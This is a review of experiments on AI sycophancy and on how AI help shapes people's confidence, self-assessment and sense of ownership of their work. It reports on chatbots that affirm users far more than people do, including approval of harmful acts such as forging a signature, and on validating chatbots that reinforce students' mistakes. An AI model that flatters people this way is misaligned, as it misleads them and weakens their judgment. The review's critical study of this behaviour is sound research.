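Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) audited 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models affirm users 49% more often than people do. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved of something the user had done or planned to do, they calculated the share that approved. On 3,027 requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models' rate was "48% higher". On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models approved 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

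The 49% appears to be the average of these three figures, so it is probably a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. If so, the models approved of about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests for advice.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit readers had blamed the poster, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

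| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right", approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −10% |

Approval also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person in the conflict. After approval, 50% did so, compared with 75% after disapproval.

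Neither the tone nor the label changed these effects on people's judgments. People trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. Knowing that praise comes from a machine may therefore give a professional little protection. Knowing how often the machine gives undeserved praise might help more, but these experiments did not test that.

Criticism may account for part of each effect. The figures in the table imply that people who received approval averaged about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 in the three experiments, while those who received disapproval averaged about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. Nearly all the variation between experiments was in the disapproval groups. People may have resisted criticism more when the conflict was their own.

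Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral group because people often read "neutral" replies as implicit approval. If an assistant edits a lawyer's draft without comment, the lawyer might likewise take that as approval. One way around this is to have the neutral assistant present several perspectives, as in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*.

### Ordinary assistants compared with no assistant

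In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann included decisions made without a chatbot. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, or sharing money with a stranger. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their final choice right away. For others, they chatted for about three minutes before choosing, with either an ordinary assistant or one given an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

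The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 settings. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this with two effects, β₁ for people leaning towards a higher choice (more money in stocks, say) and β₂ for people leaning towards a lower one:

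change in the gap = β₁ − β₂ = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 standard deviations

The assistant closed about a fifth of the gap between the two groups, which was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot. A positive result would have meant that the gap widened. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 settings, although many of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The only marginally significant widening was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that the assistant would widen the gap, although the survey may have encouraged this answer by asking about sycophancy first.

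Sycophancy still had an effect. With the extra instruction, supportive considerations rose to 77% of the total and the narrowing almost disappeared. People ended up about where they would have been without a chatbot, so they lost the benefit of the advice but did not become more extreme.

One explanation Conlon and Schwardmann offer is that people expect assistants to be agreeable and discount their praise. Suppose half of a lawyer's drafts are good, and her assistant praises 95% of the good ones and 70% of the weak ones. If she knows these rates, praise should raise her belief that a draft is good from 50% to only 58%, while criticism should lower it to 14%. Over many drafts, her belief averages 50%, which matches the share that are good. If she instead thinks the assistant praises only 20% of weak drafts, praise raises her belief to 83%, and her average belief is 69%. On this account, praise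 misleads her only to the extent that she underestimates how often the assistant praises weak drafts.

Experience with AI may teach people to discount flattery. The main evidence for this is that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than less frequent users did (p = 0.02). People who used AI for work also moved further than others, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Weekly users also rated the chats as more useful, by 0.43 standard deviations, so they may instead have moved further because they followed the advice more closely.

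That second reading better fits a result from one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which approval had a larger effect on people with positive attitudes to AI. If people who like AI follow it more, they will hold their first view more firmly when the AI only approves, and move away from it when the AI also raises good objections. Heavy use would protect a professional only if her AI assistant gives her real criticism.

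### Why the results differ

People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment moved away from their first leanings but became more confident in their final choices. For each decision, they rated how certain they were that the best answer lay within a narrow range around their choice, and chatting with the ordinary assistant raised this certainty. A lawyer could similarly drop a weak argument on the assistant's advice and become surer than before that her brief is right. In settings with a correct answer, accuracy also improved, by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the extra confidence was justified. But Conlon and Schwardmann do not compare the size of the two changes, so we don't know whether confidence rose more than the improvement in accuracy justified. In settings that depended on personal preferences, confidence could not be checked against a correct answer.

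Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that confidence rose. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions to create four "personas", and 200 people each discussed three policy topics with one of them. The topics were content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The objective persona had instructions to value accuracy over agreement while remaining respectful, and the ordinary one had no extra instructions. The researchers also tested all four on existing benchmarks, including one in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer:

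| Persona | Validated the user | Accuracy after repeated pressure | Discussions after which confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 82% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 78% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 45% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 9% | 9.7% |

Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas (p = 0.298). With about 50 people per persona, confidence fell in roughly 20 discussions with the objective persona and roughly 5 with the ordinary one, but the overall test across the four personas narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic persona than with the ordinary one. That difference may be noise, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if more affirmation always meant more confidence.

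The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so the rise of 0.38 may have little to do with AI. People who spend several minutes arguing about plastics may become more confident just from thinking about the topic. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison suggests that chatting has some effect of its own, although their no-chat group also had less time to think.

Much of the disagreement between these experiments arises because they compare affirming chatbots with different things. The effects are large compared with a disapproving chatbot and smaller compared with a chat about pets. There may be no detectable effect on confidence compared with an ordinary assistant, as Batista and Griffiths' rule-discovery experiment also suggested. This is because the ordinary assistant already validates people most of the time. Studies that compare ordinary assistants with extra-sycophantic ones may therefore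 miss an effect that both have.

The information in the advice also matters. An assistant that helps someone estimate a tax bill can do the arithmetic, so even a flattering one may give the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's choices converged more when the assistant gave more objective facts, and that the balance of supporting and opposing considerations predicted convergence better than flattery did. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts. In a quarrel between friends, the chatbot has only the user's account. The approving replies in Cheng and colleagues' study were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so they gave people little reason to reconsider.

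Feedback on a professional's draft can resemble either case. If a lawyer asks whether a limitation period has expired, a good assistant can correct her by citing a statute. But it can offer little except an opinion on whether her opening paragraph is elegant, and she learns almost nothing from that opinion if it is always favourable.

### Whether people want more affirmation

Affirmation could become self-reinforcing if people who receive it seek out more. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated approving replies 9 to 15% better than disapproving ones, trusted their source 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective persona lower on respect and satisfaction than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective persona and 4.41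 with the ordinary one.

These results show that people dislike criticism, or at least the way these chatbots deliver it, but not that they want more praise than ordinary assistants give. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary persona and the two sycophantic ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later conversation, though this difference was only marginally significant. So professionals may avoid an assistant that challenges them without seeking one that flatters them more than ordinary assistants already do.

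People may also fail to recognise affirmation as a bias. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw affirming chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, and some of Cheng and colleagues' participants called approving chatbots "objective" or "honest". Both findings are evidence against the idea that people knowingly correct for flattery, though people might still give agreeable replies less weight out of habit.

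This matters for self-assessment because people give more weight to praise that seems to come from a fair judge. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval did more to convince people they were in the right when they thought its source was objective. A lawyer who sees her AI assistant as neutral may take its compliments more seriously than those of a colleague who wants to stay on good terms with her.

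### From opinions to professional skill

Few of these experiments involve a skill, and someone can become too sure about gun control, or about who was to blame for a quarrel, without misjudging how well she does her job. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to professional work. In it, 24 students new to machine learning tried to improve two faulty prediction models, each with four planted errors. For one model they used a chatbot that validated their mistaken beliefs about the problem, and for the other they used one that corrected those beliefs.

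Students performed worse with the validating chatbot and corrected fewer of their misconceptions, as measured by true-or-false quizzes before and after the task. They also relied more often on its bad advice. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference between them. If professionals are equally unaware, asking them whether their assistant flatters them will reveal little. But the correcting chatbot also gave students better information, so its advantage cannot be attributed to less affirmation alone. The quizzes also tested students' beliefs about the task rather than about their own ability.

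In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails, a complaint about the wrong headphones and a message to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got feedback from one of the four personas at least twice, and revised the draft themselves. An AI grader, blind to the persona, scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points on average, and final quality did not differ significantly between personas (p = 0.959). People added about 15 words with the objective persona and 7 with the mildly sycophantic one, so criticism may have prompted more work without measurably improving the emails. The emails may have been too easy for better feedback to matter.

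Naveed and Fain report the quality of the emails but not the writers' own ratings of them. Including those ratings would have let the study test for overestimation. If the sycophantic personas had led people to rate equally good emails more highly, that would have been direct evidence that affirmation distorts how people judge their own work.

Naveed and Fain compared feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a short remark from the user. Saying "I wrote" the work made the ordinary persona's feedback more positive in 79.5% of non-tied comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. Saying "I really like" it did so in 94.7%. Instructions to be objective reduced both figures to about 65%. A lawyer who says that she wrote a draft and is pleased with it is therefore likely to get a warmer review than she would without those remarks.

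All of these experiments took place in a single sitting, so they cannot show whether any change in confidence lasted a week. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had six or seven chats in a session that typically lasted an hour, which allows a limited check of whether the effect builds up. The ordinary assistant's effect on choices did not differ significantly between the first five decisions and the last five (p = 0.36). But each chat was about a new problem, and people switched between more and less sycophantic assistants, so no single belief received repeated support, as it would for a lawyer who hears every morning that she writes well.

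## Experiments on how well people judge work done with AI

People can misjudge work they did with AI even if the AI never compliments them. Several experiments have varied whether people got AI help, or what kind they got, and then measured how well they judged the result. None varied praise, so they can show how assistance affects self-judgment but not how affirmation does. The two are easy to confuse because professionals often get both in the same reply.

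Finished text can affirm a user's ideas without explicitly praising them. Suppose a lawyer gives an AI assistant six rough points for a brief and gets back three polished pages that use all six. A colleague would probably have cut or questioned any point they thought was hopeless, so the lawyer may take the inclusion of all six as approval. The pages also sound like the work of someone who knows the subject, and because the points are hers, she may credit that expertise to herself.

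AI assistance could also raise a professional's confidence without any affirmation. The work took less effort, and she may treat ease as a sign of doing well. She may also think, often correctly, that the assistant is more likely to be right than she is. An experiment that only gives or withholds AI cannot separate these causes from affirmation. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same draft and vary only the comments that came with it.

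### Law-school admission problems

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people solve 20 logical-reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT. Participants had to send it at least one prompt per problem. They rated their confidence after each answer, and at the end they guessed how many problems they had solved correctly.

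Participants who used AI averaged 13.0 points, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. On average, the participants who used AI guessed that they had scored 16.5. The paper reports a gain of three points and an overestimate of about four, but both differences are close to 3.5.

In a second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues added their own group without AI and promised everyone a bonus for guessing their score accurately. They analysed 452 people:

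| | People | Average score (out of 20) | Average guess | Overestimate | Sensitivity (area under the ROC curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 |

In the second experiment, people without AI overestimated themselves just as much as people who used ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised people's scores and their guesses of those scores by about the same amount. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI causes overestimation, although the paper lists among its findings that AI "leads to overestimation of performance". ChatGPT also didn't make people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, since sensitivity was poor in both groups.

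The comparison is flawed because Fernandes and colleagues excluded 5 of the 250 people recruited to work with AI but 43 of the 250 recruited to work without it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If people who rush also guess their scores differently, the exclusions may have hidden a real difference between the groups.

People's answers before the first experiment reveal more about unspoken affirmation. They predicted that they would solve 16.0 problems with AI, and afterwards they guessed that they had solved 16.5. Most of the error was therefore there before ChatGPT had answered anything, and working through 20 of its fluent answers added only half a point. People also thought ChatGPT alone would get 17.7 right, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. Much of their apparent overconfidence in themselves may have been overconfidence in the tool.

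Less than an hour of work with AI did not change how many problems participants thought they could solve without it. Their estimate averaged 11.6 both before and after the session, which was probably too high, given that Jansen and colleagues' participants solved 9.5. Overplacement also barely changed. The average participant expected to beat 67% of the others and afterwards claimed to have beaten 69%.

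### The flattened Dunning-Kruger pattern

In many studies, low scorers overestimate themselves a lot, while high scorers are nearly accurate or underestimate themselves. This pattern, called the Dunning-Kruger effect, can arise partly by chance. If someone who knows her usual level well scores low because of bad luck, her estimate of her score will look inflated.

To allow for this, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model in which each person has an underlying skill θ. The model expects her to get a share Φ(θ) of the problems right, where Φ is the standard normal curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. It expects her to guess that she got this share right:

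Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Here b is a bias common to the group, and σ is the noise in people's knowledge of their own skill. A positive b pushes everyone's guess up. A σ above 1 pulls guesses towards the middle, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low. The Dunning-Kruger effect requires both. The model treats a guess of 20 as "20 or more", since nobody could guess higher.

In the first experiment, the estimates were b = 0.45 and σ = 1.01 with AI, and b = 0.23 and σ = 1.78 for Jansen and colleagues' participants. For a weak and a strong performer, these values imply:

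| True level (out of 20) | Guess without AI | Guess with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| 16.8 | 15.1 | 18.5 |

Without AI, the weak performer overestimates their own performance and the strong one underestimates it, but with AI both overestimate it. The difference was in the same direction in the second experiment, where σ was 1.13 with AI and 1.53 without, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

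This flattening may have little to do with self-knowledge. About 59% of participants said they relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and taking the answer. If most people hand in ChatGPT's answers, their scores cluster around ChatGPT's score, and the remaining differences depend more on luck than on skill. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware. In the raw figures, the lowest-scoring group of AI users still overestimated their scores by 4.5 points, and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

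The model's estimates also show why the comparison group matters. In the first experiment, the bias with AI was about twice that of Jansen and colleagues' participants, but those participants came from a different study, so the result is weaker evidence that AI inflates self-assessment than it appears. In the second experiment, the bias was lower with AI (0.63) than without (0.75).

The two groups without AI differ from each other far more than the two AI groups do. In the model, Jansen and colleagues' participants overestimated by a little over one point, and the new group by nearly four. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between their experiments to the smaller sample in the second. A small sample makes an estimate less certain, but the 95% ranges for the two no-AI groups (0.21 to 0.25 and 0.58 to 0.95) are far from overlapping. Something else must differ, perhaps the recruitment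 or the promised bonus, and that difference could also explain the apparent effect of AI in the first experiment.

### AI literacy

Fernandes and colleagues also asked AI users about their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it. People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. In the second experiment, they were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

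These correlations are small, since a correlation of 0.2 means that technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The correlations for critical appraisal and practical use were even weaker, and most of them could be due to chance. People also rated their own literacy, so someone who tends to rate herself highly would do so on both the questionnaire and the test. The result is a reason to doubt that knowing more about AI protects professionals from misjudging their work, but it is not evidence that a training course would make them worse at judging it.

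### An AI that was wrong by design

Following ChatGPT's advice raised people's scores on the law-school problems, so it is hard to tell when they were wrong to trust it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing six questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. All were about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, everyone could decline to answer, and some could also see the AI's answer.

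In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions. With AI available, they declined 6% and 3%. The third experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence, and it offered half of them 10 cents for each right answer, with a 10-cent penalty for each wrong one and nothing for declining:

| | No AI | No AI, money at stake | AI | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
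| Declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Right answers | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| Confidence minus share right | 2 | 5 | 66 | 57 |

The last row, which is not in the paper, is a crude test of calibration. Without AI, people's confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI and no money at stake, they were overconfident by 66 points. Across all the experiments with no money at stake, accuracy was 9.2% with AI and 27.5% without it. Using AI nearly doubled confidence when money was at stake and raised it by a factor of two and a half when it was not.

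People with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have used the AI's answer instead of one they knew or could have guessed.

With money at stake, people consulted the AI slightly less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and got more answers right. But their confidence with AI barely changed, and they still almost never declined to answer. In the last two experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the stakes at every question. People with AI then declined 8% of questions instead of 2% in one experiment, and 7% instead of 1% in the other, where the AI's answer appeared automatically. People without AI declined about 40% under the same stakes. The sums were small, so a lawyer who could lose a client might be more careful.

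Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that relying on the AI cannot have been sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong. The design ensured that relying on it would not help, but participants had no way to know that in advance. The stronger models the researchers also tried were frequently right on all but the hardest question, so someone used to those models had reason to expect a correct answer. If the AI had been right three times in four, the same confidence would have been almost perfectly calibrated. The experiments are better evidence that people's confidence depends on whether they have an answer, and much less on whether that particular answer warrants confidence.

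People also rated their confidence in the answer rather than in themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. So confidence in an answer may turn into confidence in oneself, but they did not test this. They suggest that fluent answers lower the point at which people feel they know enough. That would fit the idea of unspoken affirmation, but trust in the AI would also explain the results.

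### Handing over memory, judgment and effort

More complete help from AI does not necessarily raise confidence further. In an experiment on diagnostic decisions, *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* compared people who had different amounts of AI support for remembering information and for making the judgment. It directly measured how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the match was closest for people working unaided. Those who handed over only the judgment were overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgment were underconfident.

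One possible reason is that people who have neither recalled the facts nor weighed them have little basis for feeling sure. People can also become underconfident without losing any confidence, if the AI raises their accuracy more than they realise. Either way, the kind of help seems to matter. A lawyer whose assistant recommends a course of action may be too sure of it, while one whose assistant also gathers all the material may underrate the result.

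*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) examines a different mistake, treating assisted performance as evidence of unaided ability. In a logic-puzzle experiment, 124 people used clues to work out the order of six objects. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI hints, then alone again. Each hint revealed the correct place of one object and deducted a fraction of a point. The hints contained no praise and hardly any text, so fluency can't explain the results.

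The researchers used people's speed in the middle period, in correctly placed objects per minute, to predict their speed when working alone afterwards. The prediction was 0.22 too high for people who had used hints and 0.15 too low for people who had not. Errors from this kind of prediction balance out across the whole group, so the difference between the two groups' errors, 0.37, is more useful than either error alone. It is about a tenth of the hint users' later speed of 3.42.

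Participants did not predict their own scores, so this result does not measure calibration or even self-assessment. It shows how wrong a person would be if she judged herself by her assisted results. Participants also chose whether to take hints, so those who took them may have been the ones who were struggling. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, but the result is weaker. People with cheap hints improved by 1.32 objects per minute from the first period to the last, and people with no access to hints improved by 1.95, a difference that was only marginally significant on a one-sided test.

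People can reasonably learn something about their own ability from assisted results, since hint users did get faster, but they shouldn't count all of the assisted speed as their own. Under the learning rule, when a lawyer credited herself with the assistant's contribution, her estimate of her own ability settled at a higher level, even when real outcomes were plentiful. The puzzle result suggests that an assistant's contribution can be modest when it gives only single hints, but an assistant that drafts whole briefs presumably adds much more.

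### Students who judged AI's effect well

People do not always misjudge work done with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed some students to use any AI tool and forbade the others. All students then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points on the first test and 3.9 on the second.

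At the end, students estimated how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them if they had been allowed to use it. Both groups estimated a benefit. The average estimate from students allowed to use AI was close to the real effect, while students forbidden to use it overestimated the benefit.

Fernandes and colleagues' participants also expected too much of AI before they started, but using it did not correct their expectations. Unlike them, the students soon had to work without AI. They learned with it, took a test alone, and a week later took another test and wrote a second essay alone. Struggling with a question about gene editing may have given them some idea of how much they had learned. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment did not vary whether students worked alone before making their estimates.

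Students judged the effect of AI on their scores, and Contractor and Reyes compared group averages. Individual errors can cancel in an average, so the result does not show that individual students were well calibrated about their own performance. It is also limited because about 30% of the students allowed to use AI chose not to.

The students who mainly had AI write for them got better marks on the essay they wrote with AI, but had no such advantage on the one they wrote alone a week later. Any of them who judged their understanding by the first essay would have been too optimistic. They made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, so the pattern needs a larger study.

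### What helps people monitor themselves

If working alone corrects people's judgment, an assistant could build some of that work into the conversation. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tried this with Deep3, a chatbot with three modes. In the "future-self explanations" mode, the chatbot explains something, asks the user to explain it back in their own words, and comments on the attempt. Of the other two modes, one offers counterarguments, and the other gives hints instead of full answers. The researchers randomly assigned 85 people, most of them students, to one of these modes or to a standard chatbot, and asked them to learn a concept and solve a puzzle.

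On the concept task, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at an average of 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher scored their explanations at an average of 1.90 out of 3. With future-self explanations, the average self-rating was 4.32 and the average score was 2.36. When both measures are converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between them shrinks from about 28 points to about 4. Roughly two-thirds of that reduction came from the researcher's higher scores and the rest from lower self-ratings.

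Eleftheriou and colleagues call these users the most "calibrated", but they compared average ratings with average marks on a different scale, which does not measure calibration in the strict sense. Someone who gives "I understand this" a 5 is not predicting full marks. The improvement in marks on this task also narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.073), with only about 21 people in each group. The standard chatbot gave longer answers and lacked the quizzes and summaries that came with the other modes, so explaining back may not be the only cause of the differences.

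Telling people how they did is a more direct remedy. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju had 249 people solve two sets of six logic problems with advice from an AI that was right on four problems in each set. After each set, people guessed how many they had answered correctly. Between the sets, some did a tutorial of four more problems that gave the right answers and explained any mistakes they made.

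*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed these data. Among tutorial users who had misjudged their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. This measures self-assessment by comparing each person's guess with their score, but it ignores the direction of the error and does not cover confidence in single answers. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because people who guess badly once tend to guess better the next time. The before-and-after figures alone can't separate this from the effect of the tutorial.

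Better self-assessment did not protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, the tutorial changed their share of correct final answers by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% range −8.9 to +6.0). He and colleagues also found that people who had underestimated themselves judged their scores more accurately after the tutorial, but then used the AI's advice less appropriately and did worse. The researchers suggest that these people came to feel superior to the AI when they learned they were better than they had thought. A lawyer who judges her own ability accurately therefore still has to judge how capable the assistant is.

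The largest trial with working adults focused on planning. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 knowledge workers write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, including one on whether a city should adopt a four-day working week. For the first brief, about half used an interface that made them specify their message, reader and goal, then break the task into parts, before the AI produced a draft. No one used this interface for the second brief.

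The scaffold improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, and people who had used it also wrote slightly better second briefs (by 0.07 points). An AI grader gave these scores, and human raters who read 107 of the briefs saw a larger advantage. But the first brief took 28 minutes with the scaffold and 16 without it. People who had used it also reported more mental effort, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful, by about a third of a point out of five.

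People thought less of the AI when it was helping them do better work. People also overrate AI's usefulness. Kewenig and colleagues cite experienced software developers who believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and AI users can also overestimate how much time it saves them. Companies that train assistants on users' ratings may remove the steps that make people plan.

The trial did not measure calibration. Participants answered 13 questions about how they planned and wrote, and the only reliable change was that scaffold users reported breaking the task into smaller steps. Participants also rated their own performance, but Kewenig and colleagues used this rating only as one of five items in a mental workload score. Comparing it with the quality of each brief would show at least roughly whether the people who wrote better briefs knew they had done so.

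## Studies of ownership and credit for work made with AI

A professional can judge the quality of her work correctly and still be wrong about how much of the credit is hers. Suppose a lawyer is writing a report on a client's data-protection risks. She gives an AI assistant her notes, takes two of her five recommendations from its reply, rewrites most of the text and sends the report out under her own name.

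A professional who writes a report on data-protection risks with an AI assistant may feel that the report is hers, which is called psychological ownership. She may claim authorship, for example by signing the report without mentioning the AI. She may remember or misremember which recommendations came from the assistant. She may also infer from the report that she is good at assessing data-protection risks.

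These four judgments can differ. She may feel that the report is the assistant's work when she sends it, but sign it because the firm's reports always carry a lawyer's name. A month later, she may remember all five recommendations as her own. If the client then praises the report, she may think more highly of her expertise, or she may not, because she recalls that it took her an hour. Only the last judgment is about her ability, so studies of the other three are relevant to overconfidence only if those judgments affect that one.

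### Claiming text that does not feel like one's own

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler and colleagues named the tendency of people to claim authorship of AI text they do not feel they own. In two studies, with 30 and 96 people, participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text, but they did not publicly name the AI as its author. The more influence they had on a text, the more it felt like theirs.

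This is not necessarily self-deception, because people who admit that a text isn't theirs haven't fooled themselves. It also happens with human ghostwriters. When participants thought the ghostwriter was a human rather than an AI, they were more likely to see the ghostwriter as the text's owner, and the gap between ownership and declared authorship was wider. They may have been following the convention that ghostwriters go unnamed.

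Later work has added other reasons for keeping quiet about using AI. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that did not. People's willingness to disclose the AI's help depended heavily on local norms and on the audience. Some feared that others would assume they had done nothing themselves, and one was proud of the work but wary of the stigma. So if a lawyer doesn't mention using AI, we learn little about how much credit she privately gives herself.

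### When people own or disown the work

*The convergence paradox* cites research that traces psychological ownership to investing oneself in something, controlling it and knowing it closely. AI can weaken all three. One of Wei and colleagues' respondents said of a task they disowned, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another would not call a codebase their own work because they did not understand much of it. People also disowned writing that didn't sound like them. Rejecting bad output sometimes strengthened their sense of ownership, because it helped them work out what they wanted.

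In the survey, 63% said they could definitely have managed without AI on the tasks they disowned, compared with 42% on the tasks they owned. Two respondents who had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels knew they couldn't draw, but felt strong ownership of the books once AI had drawn the pictures. People can therefore feel that work is theirs and still have a realistic view of their unaided ability, so researchers shouldn't use ownership as a substitute for measuring self-assessment. Only 52 people completed the survey, mostly heavy AI users from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages may not apply to professionals in general.

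Experiments also find that ownership falls when people hand over control. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, ownership fell when people did little more than prompt the AI and approve its output. Students interviewed for *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* also described weaker ownership when they outsourced work, but kept it when they set the goals, revised in their own voice and could explain the result. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 408 participants, found that using AI reduced both ownership and the perceived meaning of work, though less so among people satisfied with their jobs.

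Felt ownership can also rise while a person's share of the work falls. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter with an editor that suggested one sentence at a time (the order varied). Participants felt less ownership of the two texts written with AI, by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. The type of document may explain some of that gap, since the email was always the text written without AI. For half of the participants, the researchers tailored the suggestions to a sample of the person's earlier writing. These people felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, although they put about five percentage points more AI text into their drafts. An assistant that learns a lawyer's style could therefore make a document feel more like hers even as she writes less of it. In Draxler and colleagues'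 studies, however, personalisation made no difference to the ghostwriter effect.

### Programming students' credit for their code

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), 55 students at an Australian university solved three short programming problems using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group scored 89%, compared with 69% for the Google group. But they called 45% of the submitted code their own, compared with 81% for the Google group, and scored 2.92 on a five-point ownership scale, compared with 4.30. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the Google group. The ChatGPT group had spent less time on the problems, about 16 minutes compared with 24, which could account for some of the difference in memory.

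The 45% credit that students with ChatGPT claimed may have been about right. Of these 29 students, 15 pasted in the instructions and accepted ChatGPT's solution, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. If the first group deserved no credit and the second deserved between 81% (the share students without AI claimed) and 100%, the average deserved share would be between 39% and 48%. This rough calculation doesn't suggest that students as a group took too much credit right after the work, though individual students may have claimed far too much or too little.

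The students also showed little reluctance to share authorship with ChatGPT. Only 2 of the 29 claimed sole authorship, and 11 named ChatGPT as a co-author or the main author. Bergh and colleagues nevertheless see this as consistent with people's reluctance to credit AI. The students had little reason to hide their use of ChatGPT, because they were answering a research questionnaire and the researchers already knew who had used it.

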